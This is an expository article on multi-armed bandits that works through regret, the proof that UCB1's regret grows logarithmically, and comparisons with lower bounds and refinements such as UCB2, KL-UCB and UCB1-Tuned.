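# Logarithmic regret of UCB1, and whether it survives when a neural network estimates the rewards

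## The bandit problem and what a regret bound says

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice in which a learner faces several options, or arms, whose average payoffs it does not know. In each round it picks one arm and sees its payoff, aiming for a large total over all rounds. The name refers to slot machines. The model is usually applied to problems such as choosing a treatment for the next patient in a trial or an advert for the next visitor to a website. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that under a simple rule called UCB1, the total loss in the basic problem grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. UCB1 uses plain averages of past payoffs. Many current systems instead predict payoffs with a neural network, and it is much less clear whether their loss also grows only logarithmically.

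Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms* traces the bandit problem to a 1933 article by William R. Thompson, who thought it cruel to run a medical trial without adjusting the treatments when one drug was visibly doing better than another. The name came in the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush moved from studying mice in a T-shaped maze to studying people at a specially built machine with two levers.

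### Why the learner has to keep trying arms

The standard bandit problem has K arms. Arm i gives a random reward between 0 and 1, and its expected reward μᵢ stays the same throughout. In each of T rounds, the learner plays one arm and observes only that arm's reward.

That last restriction causes most of the difficulty. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, show why with a two-armed example. One arm always pays 1/2. The other pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing, so it is better by 1/4 on average. Suppose the learner tries each arm once and then always plays whichever has the higher average. With probability 1/4, the better arm pays nothing on its only trial. The learner then never plays it again and loses 1/4 per round on average for the rest of the game. If the learner could see both payoffs in every round, it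 would soon correct the error.

A sensible learner therefore has to return to arms that look bad (exploration), although each round spent on an arm that really is bad yields less reward on average than playing the best arm so far (exploitation).

### Regret

Regret puts a number on that cost. Write μ⋆ for the largest of the expected rewards and Δᵢ = μ⋆ − μᵢ for the gap of arm i. The regret after T rounds is the expected reward of playing the best arm every time, minus the expected reward the learner collects. Each play of arm i loses Δᵢ in expectation, in whatever round it happens, so one can add up the losses arm by arm:

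R(T) = Tμ⋆ − E[total reward] = Σᵢ Δᵢ · E[Nᵢ(T)]

Here Nᵢ(T) is the number of times the learner plays arm i in T rounds. According to Lattimore and Szepesvári, nearly every proof about bandits with random rewards relies on this identity. The best arm has gap zero and adds no regret, so to bound the regret it is enough to show that the learner seldom plays each of the other arms.

One of the test problems used by Auer and colleagues has two arms that pay 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, so the gap is 0.1. Over 1,000 rounds, always playing the better arm earns 900 on average. A learner that alternates between the arms earns 850 on average, so its regret is 50, which is the gap times its 500 plays of the worse arm. Regret here is computed from expected rewards, so a learner that always played the better arm but collected only 880 would still have zero regret.

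### Linear, square-root and logarithmic growth

What matters most about a regret bound is how it grows with T. The table compares the alternating learner with three other growth curves.

| Rounds T | Alternating learner (0.05·T) | √T | ln T | 10·ln T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 32 | 6.9 | 69 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 316 | 11.5 | 115 |
| 10,000,000 | 500,000 | 3,162 | 16.1 | 161 |

Linear regret means that the learner loses as much per round at the end as at the beginning. With regret of order √T, the loss per round shrinks toward zero, but a hundred times as many rounds still makes the total about ten times as large. If regret is ln T, the same increase in rounds adds only about 4.6 to the total.

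A constant factor can make a logarithmic bound larger than √T in early rounds. The factor of 10 in the last column is 1/Δ for a gap of 0.1, and logarithmic bounds do contain factors of this kind. With this factor, the logarithmic curve lies above √T until about round 8,100.

Sublinear regret is fairly easy to achieve. The National Academy of Sciences' *Herbert Robbins* (2024), a biographical memoir, describes a two-armed rule that Robbins published in 1952. The rule plays the arm that has done better so far, except at prescribed, increasingly rare times, when it plays the other arm. Its average reward per round converges to that of the better arm. How rare these exceptions should be depends on the arms' expected rewards, which the learner does not know.

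### How far an average can be wrong

UCB1 is not given the expected rewards either. It estimates each μᵢ by the sample average of the rewards observed from arm i so far. The theorem about its regret includes μᵢ and Δᵢ, but the algorithm never uses them. It requires only that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Everything then depends on how far a sample average can stray from the truth, and the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality gives a limit. Take n independent rewards between 0 and 1 with expected value μ, and let X̄ₙ be their average. The probability that the average overshoots μ by ε or more falls exponentially as n grows:

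P(X̄ₙ ≥ μ + ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

The same limit holds for undershooting. In the example, the two averages can come out in the wrong order only if the better arm's average is at least 0.05 (half the gap) below its expected value or the worse arm's average is at least 0.05 above its expected value. After 1,000 plays of each arm, each of these errors has a probability of at most exp(−5), or about 0.0067, so the probability of the wrong order is at most about 1.3 percent.

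We can also fix a tolerable error probability p and solve the inequality for ε, which gives √(ln(1/p)/(2n)). This is a confidence width, meaning that the average exceeds the true mean by more than this amount with probability at most p. The width shrinks like 1/√n, so telling apart two arms with gap Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² plays. Each play of the worse arm adds Δ to the regret, for a total of order 1/Δ. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same calculation as the intuition behind gap-dependent bounds.

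The logarithm comes from the choice of p. Giving up on the best arm for good can add as much as ΔT to the regret, so the learner must keep the probability p of that mistake to around 1/T, which turns ln(1/p) into ln T. For 100,000 rounds and a tolerance of 0.05, this gives about 2,300 plays of the worse arm and a regret of 230. This calculation is only a sketch, because the inequality assumes that the number of plays n is fixed in advance. A bandit learner decides how often to play an arm by looking at the rewards, so a real proof has to cover every count that might arise.

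### Two bounds for one algorithm

Chen and colleagues prove two regret bounds for a single algorithm of the UCB family. With a confidence parameter δ between 0 and 1, they are

10 · ln(T²/δ) · Σ 1/Δᵢ  and  8 · √(K · T · ln(T²/δ)),

where the sum runs over the arms with a positive gap. The logarithmic bound is gap-dependent: it is small when the gaps are large and useless when one of them is tiny. The square-root bound is a worst-case bound and holds whatever the gaps are.

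Regret is largest when the gap between the arms' mean rewards is neither large nor tiny. Consider two arms and a million rounds. If the gap is 0.1, the learner finds the better arm early and loses little. If the gap is 0.00001, it may never find the better arm, but even a million wrong choices add only 10 to the regret. With a gap of 0.001, the learner needs about a million plays to tell the arms apart, which uses up all its rounds, and splitting those plays roughly evenly gives a regret of about 500. The hardest gap is near 1/√T, where the regret is of order √T.

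*Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) rederives a known lower bound. For every strategy and every T, the worst-case regret over problems with rewards between 0 and 1 is at least (1/20) · min(√(KT), T), which is about 70 for two arms and a million rounds. The square root appears because the worst problem is chosen after T is fixed. Regret can grow logarithmically when the problem is fixed first and T then increases, so logarithmic bounds always apply to problems with a gap between the best arm's mean reward and the others'.

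### The logarithm is also a floor

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved that no uniformly good rule can beat logarithmic growth. A rule is uniformly good if, on every problem in the class under study, its regret eventually grows more slowly than any power Tᵃ with a > 0. Some such condition is necessary, because the rule "always play arm 1" has zero regret whenever arm 1 happens to be best. For a uniformly good rule, under mild conditions on the reward distributions,

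lim inf R(T) / ln T ≥ Σ Δᵢ / KLᵢ as T → ∞,

where the sum again runs over the arms with a positive gap. KLᵢ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rewards of arm i and those of the best arm. It measures how much evidence one reward from arm i gives, on average, that it did not come from the best arm. The constant on the right depends on the arms, while the ln T is there for all of them.

We can see why by comparing the example, whose arms have mean rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, with a twin problem in which the second arm's mean reward is slightly above 0.9. A uniformly good rule must play the second arm rarely in the original and almost always in the twin. Only that arm's rewards differ, so the rule has to collect enough of them to distinguish the two problems. Garivier and colleagues make this exact by showing that the expected number of plays of the arm in the original, times the divergence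 between its two reward distributions, is at least the divergence between the shares of rounds it receives in the two problems. Its share is close to 0 in the original and differs from 1 by less than Tᵃ⁻¹ in the twin, so the divergence between the shares is roughly (1 − a) · ln T. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the expected number of plays must be at least about ln T divided by the divergence between the arm's two reward distributions.

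This is an asymptotic statement, so it describes a limit and gives no figure for T = 1,000. In a simulation with six arms that succeed between 0.5 and 5 percent of the time, Garivier and colleagues found that the regret of Thompson sampling, another well-known bandit algorithm, rose almost linearly at first and stayed below the asymptotic lower bound unless T was extremely large. They also prove that a slow start is unavoidable for any strategy that plays the best arm at least as often as random picking would. For arms that give a reward of 1 with probability 0.90 and 0.89, their bound implies that throughout the first 231 rounds, the worse arm's expected share of the plays so far is at least a quarter.

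Upper bounds can also be asymptotic or finite-time. Lai and Robbins constructed rules whose regret matches their lower bound in the limit. Auer and colleagues added a finite-time bound, which holds after any number of plays and has explicit constants. Substituting T = 1,000 therefore gives a numerical bound on the regret after 1,000 plays, though it is sometimes too large to be useful.

### When the best arm depends on the context

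So far we have assumed that one arm is best for everyone, which is rarely true of patients or customers. In an example from Lattimore and Szepesvári, someone who has just bought climbing shoes is more likely to buy a harness than the average visitor. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees such information, the context x, before it chooses an arm. The expected reward of arm a is now a function f⋆(x, a), and regret compares the learner with a policy that plays the best arm for each context, which is a much more demanding standard than the best single arm.

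Averaging each arm's rewards no longer works. Suppose treatment A succeeds with probability 0.9 in half of the patients and 0.1 in the rest, and treatment B does the reverse. If the learner pools all results for each treatment, both averages settle near 0.5. Choosing by those averages is no better than tossing a coin and loses 0.4 per patient on average, however long the trial runs.

Keeping separate averages for each context avoids this, provided the contexts recur. Foster and Rakhlin show that running one bandit algorithm for each of M contexts gives regret of order √(KMT), up to logarithmic factors. But a doctor may never see exactly the same medical history twice. If every context is new, the learner has no observations to average for the next patient. M then equals T, so the bound is larger than T, which the regret cannot exceed anyway.

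The solution that Foster and Rakhlin describe starts from the fact that the mean of a set of rewards r is the number v that minimizes the sum of squared errors Σ(v − r)². If we replace v with a function f(x, a) and search a class F of candidate functions for the one with the smallest squared error on all past rounds, we get a reward model. This model can make a prediction for a context that has never occurred before, because observations from every context help determine f. The class F might contain only linear functions, or every function that a neural network of a certain shape can compute.

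The theory usually assumes realizability, meaning that the true function f⋆ belongs to F. This always holds when the algorithm keeps K separate averages, because F then contains every list of K numbers, but it can fail when F is more restricted. For example, if the true rewards follow a curve and F contains only straight lines, even the best line stays wrong at some contexts no matter how much data comes in. At those contexts, a confidence interval that shrinks to zero width around the line will eventually exclude the true value.

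Even with realizability, the Hoeffding width has no direct counterpart, because it depends on n, the number of times the learner has played the arm, and that count is zero for a new context. The error of a fitted function at a new context depends instead on how tightly the past data constrain f there, which varies with the function class. An algorithm that extends UCB1 to this setting needs a substitute for n, and its regret depends on how fast that substitute grows.

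## UCB1: the algorithm, the theorem and the proof

When there is no context, the learner can simply count how often it has played each arm, and UCB1 puts that count straight into its rule. The learner first plays every arm once. From then on, it plays the arm i with the largest value of

X̄ᵢ + √(2 ln t / nᵢ)

Here t is the number of rounds so far, nᵢ is the number of times the learner has played arm i, and X̄ᵢ is the average reward from those plays. The whole expression is the arm's index. Cesa-Bianchi states the complete algorithm in two lines in the lecture slides *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*.

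The square root is the Hoeffding width √(ln(1/p)/(2n)) with the error probability p set to t⁻⁴. Bandit theorists call adding it to the average optimism, because the learner treats each arm as if its expected reward were at the top of the range consistent with the data. If an arm's index is high because its average is high, playing it probably earns a good reward. The index can also be high because the learner has hardly played the arm, and then playing it shrinks the width, so an index that was too high soon comes down.

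The ln t in the numerator ensures that UCB1 never abandons an arm permanently. While an arm goes unplayed, nᵢ stays fixed and the width grows until the arm has the largest index again. This growth is slow, only about 29 percent between round 1,000 and round 100,000.

The rule uses neither the gaps nor the total number of rounds T, whereas a simpler strategy needs both to set the length of its trial phase. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, considers a learner that plays two arms equally often during a trial phase and then commits to the one with the higher average. If the learner knows T and the gap Δ, it can choose the length of the trial phase so that the regret is at most 2 ln(TΔ²)/Δ + 2/Δ. For a gap of 0.1 and 100,000 rounds, this bound is about 158. A learner that does not know the gap cannot work out how long the trial phase should be. With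 more than two arms, the smallest gap also determines how long every arm is tried, including arms that are obviously bad.

### A few rounds by hand

Consider the two arms that give a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0.8. Suppose the better arm gives 0 on its first trial, while the worse arm gives 1 on its first three trials and 0 on its fourth. The table shows each arm's average reward plus its width at the start of each round.

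| Round | Better arm (0.9) | Worse arm (0.8) | Arm played | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | better | 0 |
| 2 | – | – | worse | 1 |
| 3 | 0 + 1.18 = 1.18 | 1 + 1.18 = 2.18 | worse | 1 |
| 4 | 0 + 1.48 = 1.48 | 1 + 1.05 = 2.05 | worse | 1 |
| 5 | 0 + 1.67 = 1.67 | 1 + 0.96 = 1.96 | worse | 0 |
| 6 | 0 + 1.79 = 1.79 | 0.75 + 0.90 = 1.65 | better | 1 |
| 7 | 0.50 + 1.34 = 1.84 | 0.75 + 0.95 = 1.70 | better | 1 |

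By round 6, the width of the worse arm has fallen from 1.18 to 0.90, while that of the better arm, which still has only one observation, has risen to 1.79. The learner therefore goes back to the better arm, even though its average is still zero. If the worse arm had given a reward of 1 every time, including in round 5, the learner would still have gone back in round 7, when the better arm's index would have been 1.89 and the worse arm's 1.85.

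A learner that compared only the averages would get stuck here, as in the two-armed example in the previous section. *Multi-armed Bandits* (Ganesh, 2019) gives the chance of this unlucky start as μ₂(1 − μ₁), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the expected rewards of the better and worse arms. Here the chance is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the gap between the arms is 0.1, so each later round adds at least 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.008 to the expected regret.

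### Where the rule came from

Lai and Robbins already used upper confidence bounds in 1985, but differently from UCB1. Their rule goes through the arms in a fixed cycle and compares each arm with the current leader. The leader is the arm with the highest average reward among those that have had at least a certain share of the plays. The learner plays the arm whose turn it is if that arm's upper confidence bound is at least as high as the leader's plain average. Otherwise it plays the leader.

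Ren and Zhang (2024) point out in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* that, because of the cycle, the 1985 rules do not simply compute an index for each arm and play the arm with the highest one. Auer and colleagues' description of them in those terms is therefore not quite right. Ren and Zhang credit the first upper-confidence rule that does work this way to a 1987 paper by Lai alone, *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*. Lai proved such rules optimal in the limit for reward distributions from an exponential family, a class that includes coin flips and normal distributions. The learner has to know T in advance because T appears in the index.

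Agrawal's *Sample mean based index policies with O(logn) regret* (1995) removed the fixed horizon and made the index much easier to compute. Agrawal's indices depend on an arm's rewards only through their average, whereas Lai and Robbins' bounds can depend on the entire sequence. The regret is still logarithmic, though in some cases with a larger constant. Auer and colleagues call UCB1 a simple variant of Agrawal's policy, and Cesa-Bianchi credits the formula to Agrawal in his slides.

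All these results concern the limit of large T. *Finite-Time Regret Bounds for the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 1998), a preliminary version of the 2002 paper, proved bounds of the form a + b log T + c log² T that hold after any number of rounds. The squared term eventually dominates. At T = 100,000, ln T is about 11.5 and its square is about 133.

The 2002 paper removes the square for UCB1, for any reward distributions between 0 and 1. It also proves a logarithmic bound for a randomized rule that tries a random arm with a probability falling like 1/t, but to use that rule the learner must know a lower bound on the smallest gap.

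### The theorem

Suppose that UCB1 runs on K ≥ 2 arms whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Theorem 1 of Auer and colleagues states that for every number of rounds T,

R(T) ≤ 8 · Σ (ln T)/Δᵢ + (1 + π²/3) · Σ Δⱼ

The first sum runs over the arms with a positive gap and the second over all arms. Only the first term grows with T. The constant factor in the second term is about 4.29, and no gap exceeds 1, so that term is less than 4.29 times the number of arms.

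The theorem follows from a bound on how often the learner plays each worse arm:

E[Nᵢ(T)] ≤ 8 ln T / Δᵢ² + 1 + π²/3

Multiplying this by Δᵢ and adding up over the arms gives the regret bound.

A logarithmic bound is possible only because R(T) compares expected rewards. As Seldin explains, the actual total rewards fluctuate by order √T. If regret compared the learner with whichever arm happened to give the highest total reward in a particular run, the best possible bound would also be of order √T.

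### The proof

Pick one worse arm i and one best arm, and let ℓ be a whole number that we choose later. We concede the first ℓ plays of arm i and count only the plays beyond them:

Nᵢ(T) ≤ ℓ + (number of rounds in which the learner plays arm i after at least ℓ earlier plays of it)

It remains to show that the number in brackets is small on average.

Consider one of these rounds. The game has lasted t rounds so far, in which the learner has played the best arm s times and arm i sᵢ times, with sᵢ at least ℓ. Because the learner now picks arm i, that arm's index must be at least as large as the best arm's:

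X̄⋆ + √(2 ln t / s) ≤ X̄ᵢ + √(2 ln t / sᵢ)

This requires at least one of three things:

- The best arm looks too bad: X̄⋆ ≤ μ⋆ − √(2 ln t / s).
- The bad arm looks too good: X̄ᵢ ≥ μᵢ + √(2 ln t / sᵢ).
- The bad arm's width still exceeds half the gap: √(2 ln t / sᵢ) > Δᵢ/2.

To see why, suppose that none of them holds. The best arm's index is then above μ⋆. Arm i's average is less than one width above μᵢ, so its index is less than two widths above μᵢ. Two widths are at most Δᵢ, so arm i's index is below μᵢ + Δᵢ = μ⋆. The best arm would then have the larger index, and the learner would not have picked arm i. This step uses no probability, so it holds for any sequence of rewards.

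We can rule out a width above half the gap by making ℓ large enough. Set

ℓ = ⌈8 ln T / Δᵢ²⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. After that many plays, the width of arm i is at most √(2 ln T · Δᵢ² / (8 ln T)) = Δᵢ/2, and this holds in every round up to T. The 8 is the 2 from the index times a 4, which comes from squaring the "half" in half the gap.

That leaves the two misleading averages. For a given number of plays s, the Hoeffding inequality with ε = √(2 ln t / s) gives a probability of at most

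exp(−2s · 2 ln t / s) = exp(−4 ln t) = t⁻⁴

for the best arm to look too bad. The number of plays cancels, so the limit is the same for an arm with three plays as for one with three thousand. It is also the same for the bad arm looking too good.

The actual play counts are random, so the proof allows for all of them. After t rounds, there are at most t possible values of s and at most t of sᵢ, which makes at most t² pairs. Each pair contributes two events with a probability of at most t⁻⁴ each, for a total of t² · 2t⁻⁴ = 2/t². Summed over all t, this gives

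2 · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = 2 · π²/6 = π²/3

Adding ℓ, which is at most 8 ln T / Δᵢ² + 1, completes the bound on E[Nᵢ(T)].

So misleading averages cause at most about 3.3 extra plays of each worse arm in expectation, however long the game lasts. The part of the bound that grows with T comes from the plays needed to shrink the arm's confidence width.

### Why the proof has to cover every play count

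Hoeffding's inequality holds only for a play count fixed in advance, which is why the proof sums over s and sᵢ. Ganesh's lecture notes skip this sum and insert the actual play count, which depends on the rewards. In the run above, the better arm had only one play after five rounds because that play gave no reward.

For example, suppose the learner tosses a fair coin once, stops if it shows tails, and tosses it again if it shows heads. For a single toss planned in advance, the share of heads is zero with probability 1/2. But when this learner stops after one toss, the share of heads is always zero, because it stops there only if the coin shows tails.

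Seldin calls the dependence between the count and the average "the delicate point" of the proof. The proof can handle it by treating an arm's rewards as if they were all written in a list beforehand, with each play revealing the next entry. The average after s plays is then the average of the first s entries, and the Hoeffding inequality applies for any fixed s. If the average is misleading at the count the learner actually reaches, it must be misleading at some s between 1 and t. By the union bound, the probability of this is at most the sum of the probabilities for each s, and this holds however the learner decides when to play.

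The 2 in the index also comes from the union bound. With a general number α in its place, the width is √(α ln t / n) and the Hoeffding probability is t⁻²ᵅ. There are t² pairs of counts, so the total for each t is 2t²⁻²ᵅ, and the sum over all t is finite only if α is larger than 3/2. With α = 2, the error probability for a single width is t⁻⁴. Covering the unknown play counts uses two of those four powers of t, which leaves terms that shrink like 1/t² and have a finite sum. A larger α would reduce the error probability further, but the learner would make more suboptimal plays, since the threshold ℓ is proportional to α.

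The union bound over pairs of counts is somewhat loose, because each of the two misleading averages involves only one arm's count. Seldin takes the union over each count separately, which multiplies the error probability by t instead of t². This allows α = 3/2, with an error probability of t⁻³ per count and t⁻² after the union. The constant π²/3 stays the same, and the 8 in the theorem becomes a 6. With α = 1, the same argument would give a bound of 2/t at each t, which sums to roughly 2 ln T, so the regret bound would still be logarithmic. For α below 1, the argument gives only a power of T.

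### What the bound gives for 0.9 against 0.8

With a gap of 0.1, the bound on the number of plays of the worse arm is 800 ln T + 4.29, and the regret bound is a tenth of that. The last column shows the regret of a learner that plays the worse arm in every round.

| Rounds T | Plays of the worse arm, at most | Regret of UCB1, at most | Regret of always playing the worse arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,531 | 553 | 100 |
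| 10,000 | 7,373 | 737 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 9,215 | 921 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 11,057 | 1,106 | 100,000 |

Over 100,000 rounds, the learner plays the worse arm at most about 9,200 times on average. At the threshold of 9,211 plays, the width is almost exactly 0.05, half the gap. Each tenfold increase in T adds only about 184 to the regret bound.

The bound in the first row is true but uninformative, because no learner can play an arm 5,531 times in 1,000 rounds or lose more than 100. For this problem, the bound drops below the largest possible loss only after about 7,100 rounds.

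The sketch in the previous section gave about 2,300 plays and a regret of 230 for the same two arms. UCB1's threshold is four times as high because its width allows an error probability of t⁻⁴ instead of 1/T, and the logarithm turns the fourth power into a factor of four. The learner that knows the gap and commits after a trial phase is guaranteed a regret of at most 158, about a sixth of UCB1's 921. Not knowing the gap therefore raises the regret bound by a constant factor here, but the bound still grows logarithmically.

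The learner that only compares averages has a regret of at least 800 after 100,000 rounds, which is still below the UCB1 bound. After a million rounds, its regret is at least 8,000, which exceeds the UCB1 bound of 1,106.

### What the proof needs

Very little of this argument depends on the details of UCB1. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis*, finds the same structure in the proofs for several other algorithms, including one for rewards that are linear in known features of the arms. Each proof needs one probabilistic condition, that the estimates stay close to the truth. The rest follows from two short deterministic lemmas, one about how the confidence width shrinks and the other about the errors that must occur before an optimistic learner plays a bad arm.

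UCB1 requires the confidence width around each estimate to be valid at every play count the learner might reach. As the coin example shows, a width that is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance is not enough. The sum of the failure probabilities over the whole game must also stay bounded, or at least grow no faster than logarithmically.

Auer and colleagues remark that an arm's rewards need not be independent draws from one distribution, as long as the next reward has expected value μᵢ whatever the arm's earlier rewards were. This condition allows a slot machine that becomes less erratic after each win but keeps the same average payout, but it excludes an advert whose click rate falls as visitors tire of it. Rewards of different arms may depend on each other in any way.

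The width also has to shrink fast enough each time the learner plays the arm. UCB1's width falls like 1/√n, so it gets below half the gap after a number of plays proportional to ln T. If the width were √(2 ln T) divided by the fourth root of n instead, the threshold would be 64 (ln T)²/Δᵢ⁴ plays, and the same proof would give a regret bound that grows like (ln T)².

The number of arms must be finite, because UCB1 starts by playing each arm once and would never finish with infinitely many. A large finite number also weakens the bound. Playing one arm reveals nothing about the others, so UCB1 must shrink each arm's confidence width separately. With 1,000 arms, of which 999 have a gap of 0.1, the regret bound is 999 times as large as with two arms and the same gap, and it falls below the trivial bound of 0.1 per round only after about 13 million rounds.

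Finally, the gap between the best arm and each of the others must be positive, since the threshold grows like 1/Δᵢ². For a gap of 0.001 and 100,000 rounds, the threshold is about 92 million plays, so the learner may play the wrong arm in every round without contradicting the theorem.

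## How tight the UCB1 bound is

For the arms with expected rewards 0.9 and 0.8, the theorem allows UCB1 about 800 ln T plays of the worse arm. Lai and Robbins' lower bound for the same arms is ln T / D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their reward distributions. When every reward is 0 or 1,

D = 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.0444,

so a uniformly good rule needs about 22.5 ln T plays in the long run. Both expressions are logarithmic, but the constant in the theorem is about 35 times as large. The table splits this factor into three steps.

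| Plays of the worse arm | Where the figure comes from | Regret after 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 800 ln T | UCB1 theorem | 921 |
| 200 ln T | UCB1 with a sharper analysis | 230 |
| 50 ln T | Narrower Hoeffding width | 58 |
| 22.5 ln T | Lai and Robbins' lower bound | 26 |

The last column gives only the part of the regret that grows with T.

### A loose proof and a wide interval

The first factor of four comes from the proof. The proof allows for the worse arm's average being a full width too high, so it applies only once that width is below half the gap. After thousands of plays, the average is rarely that far off.

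Garivier and Cappé's *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* (2011) contains a sharper argument that also works for UCB1. Suppose the worse arm's average is too high by at most a fifth of the gap Δ, and the best arm's index is at least μ⋆. Then the learner stops playing the worse arm once its width is below the other four fifths of the gap, which takes 2 ln T / (0.8Δ)² plays. The probability of a larger error after s plays is at most exp(−2s(0.2Δ)²). The worse arm reaches each play count s only once, so we add these probabilities over s alone, and their sum is finite. For a gap of 0.1 and 100,000 rounds, the bound falls from about 9,200 plays to about 3,700. By allowing a smaller error, we can bring the coefficient of ln T as close to 2/Δ² as we like.

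We cannot improve on 2/Δ² without changing the algorithm. Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits*, calculate how often UCB1 plays each arm when the noise is Gaussian and the width contains ln T instead of ln t. The arm with the largest index gets the next play, which shrinks its width, so the indices stay nearly equal. With accurate averages, the play counts of two arms therefore satisfy

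μ⋆ + √(2 ln T / n⋆) = μᵢ + √(2 ln T / nᵢ),  n⋆ + nᵢ = T.

For a gap of 0.1 and 100,000 rounds, the solution is about 1,730 plays of the worse arm (nᵢ). This gives a regret of 173, compared with the theorem's bound of 921. As T grows, the best arm's confidence width goes to zero and nᵢ approaches 2 ln T / Δ².

The second factor of four comes from the width, which is large enough to bound the error at every play count separately. This is wasteful because averages after 1,000 and 1,001 plays are almost the same. Garivier and Cappé group the counts into blocks of geometrically increasing size and bound the error once per block. They show that a width of √((ln t + 3 ln ln t)/(2n)) is enough, which lowers the coefficient to 1/(2Δ²), or 50 in the example.

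The remaining factor of 2.2 comes from ignoring variance. Hoeffding's inequality holds for all rewards between 0 and 1, including the most variable, which have a variance of 1/4. The two arms here have variances of 0.09 and 0.16, so their averages converge faster than in that worst case. For arms with expected rewards 0.55 and 0.45, whose variance is almost 1/4, 1/D is 49.8, and 1/(2Δ²) is only slightly larger, at 50. Auer and colleagues note that D is always at least 2Δ² and that the 2 is the best possible constant, so 1/(2Δ²) is the best coefficient that depends on the gap alone.

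### UCB2 and KL-UCB

Auer and colleagues' second algorithm, UCB2, gets close to this coefficient by choosing arms less often. It divides the game into epochs and plays one arm throughout each epoch. An arm that has already had r epochs has had about τ(r) = (1 + α)ʳ plays, rounded up, where α is a parameter between 0 and 1. The learner picks the arm with the largest average plus

√((1 + α) · ln(e·t/τ(r)) / (2τ(r)))

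and plays it τ(r + 1) − τ(r) times. The index therefore matters only at certain play counts. With α = 0.1, there are at most about 120 of them up to 100,000, so there are far fewer chances of failure to cover.

For each worse arm, the leading term of the regret bound is (1 + α)(1 + 4α) · ln(2eΔᵢ²T) / (2Δᵢ). In the example, the coefficient of the logarithm in the bound on the number of plays is 77 with α = 0.1 and 50.3 with α = 0.001. A smaller α lowers this coefficient, but the regret bound also contains a term c_α/Δᵢ, which does not depend on T and grows without limit as α goes to zero.

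KL-UCB removes the last factor as well. (An unrelated algorithm for language-model training has the same name.) Hoeffding's inequality is a simplified form of a stronger bound, in which the probability that an average of n rewards falls to x or below is at most exp(−n·d(x, μ)) for any x below μ. Here d(p, q) is the divergence between two coins with success probabilities p and q. Replacing d(x, μ) with the smaller quantity 2(x − μ)² gives Hoeffding's inequality. KL-UCB keeps the divergence, and its index for an arm is the largest q that satisfies

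n · d(X̄, q) ≤ ln t + c · ln ln t.

The regret proof for KL-UCB uses c = 3, but Garivier and Cappé recommend c = 0 in practice. Suppose that in round 1,000, an arm has an average reward of 0.8 after 100 plays. UCB1's index is 1.17, above the maximum possible expected reward. The narrower Hoeffding width gives 0.99, and KL-UCB with c = 0 gives 0.92.

When the averages are accurate, KL-UCB plays a worse arm until n · d(μᵢ, μ⋆) reaches about ln T. Garivier and Cappé prove that the expected number of plays of that arm is at most (1 + ε) ln T / d(μᵢ, μ⋆) for any ε > 0, plus terms that grow no faster than ln ln T. For rewards of 0 or 1, this bound matches Lai and Robbins' lower bound.

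The upper bound holds for all rewards between 0 and 1, because coin flips are the least concentrated of these rewards for a given mean. The bound isn't necessarily optimal for rewards other than coin flips. In a simulation with truncated exponential rewards, KL-UCB was clearly worse than a version that used the divergence for exponential distributions. *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012) also analyses a version for rewards with finitely many values, which computes each index by solving a small optimization problem.

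### Estimating the variance, and the 2002 experiments

Auer and colleagues had already tried a simpler way to use the variance. Their UCB1-Tuned replaces UCB1's width with

√((ln t / n) · min(1/4, V)),

where V is the arm's sample variance plus √(2 ln t / n). They could not prove a regret bound for it, and *UCB-min* (2026) still describes it as lacking formal guarantees.

The usual proof fails for UCB1-Tuned because the width is at most √(ln t / (4n)), and for a width of that size Hoeffding's inequality limits the error probability only to t^(−1/2). The sum of these bounds grows like √T. For arms with expected rewards 0.55 and 0.45, UCB1-Tuned would typically play the worse arm about 25 ln T times. This is half of what Lai and Robbins' bound requires of a uniformly good rule, which suggests that the expected regret of UCB1-Tuned grows faster than logarithmically on some problems.

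UCB1-Tuned did very well in the 2002 experiments by Auer and colleagues, which used seven problems with rewards of 0 or 1. Three problems had two arms, with expected rewards of 0.9 and 0.6 in the first, 0.9 and 0.8 in the second, and 0.55 and 0.45 in the third. The other four had ten arms. Each experiment lasted 100,000 plays, and the published curves are averages over 100 runs. The curves omit UCB1, but the paper reports that UCB1-Tuned did substantially better than UCB1 in essentially all the experiments. UCB2 with α = 0.001 was always slightly worse than UCB1-Tuned.

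Decaying ε-greedy, which tries a random arm with a probability falling like 1/t, was almost always the best rule when optimally tuned. But Auer and colleagues gave it the true gap between the two best arms and searched for a good exploration constant for each problem. With a poor constant, its performance usually deteriorated quickly. Even with a good one, it did less well on two of the ten-armed problems, because it explores all arms equally often, regardless of the rewards they have given.

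A hundred runs are too few to judge a rule that occasionally fails badly. Garivier and Cappé repeated the problem with 0.9 and 0.8 using 50,000 runs of up to 20,000 rounds. They found that results from 1,000 runs or fewer were unreliable and typically made risky algorithms look too good, especially UCB1-Tuned, which they call "a very risky algorithm". With enough runs, UCB1-Tuned did slightly worse on average than KL-UCB.

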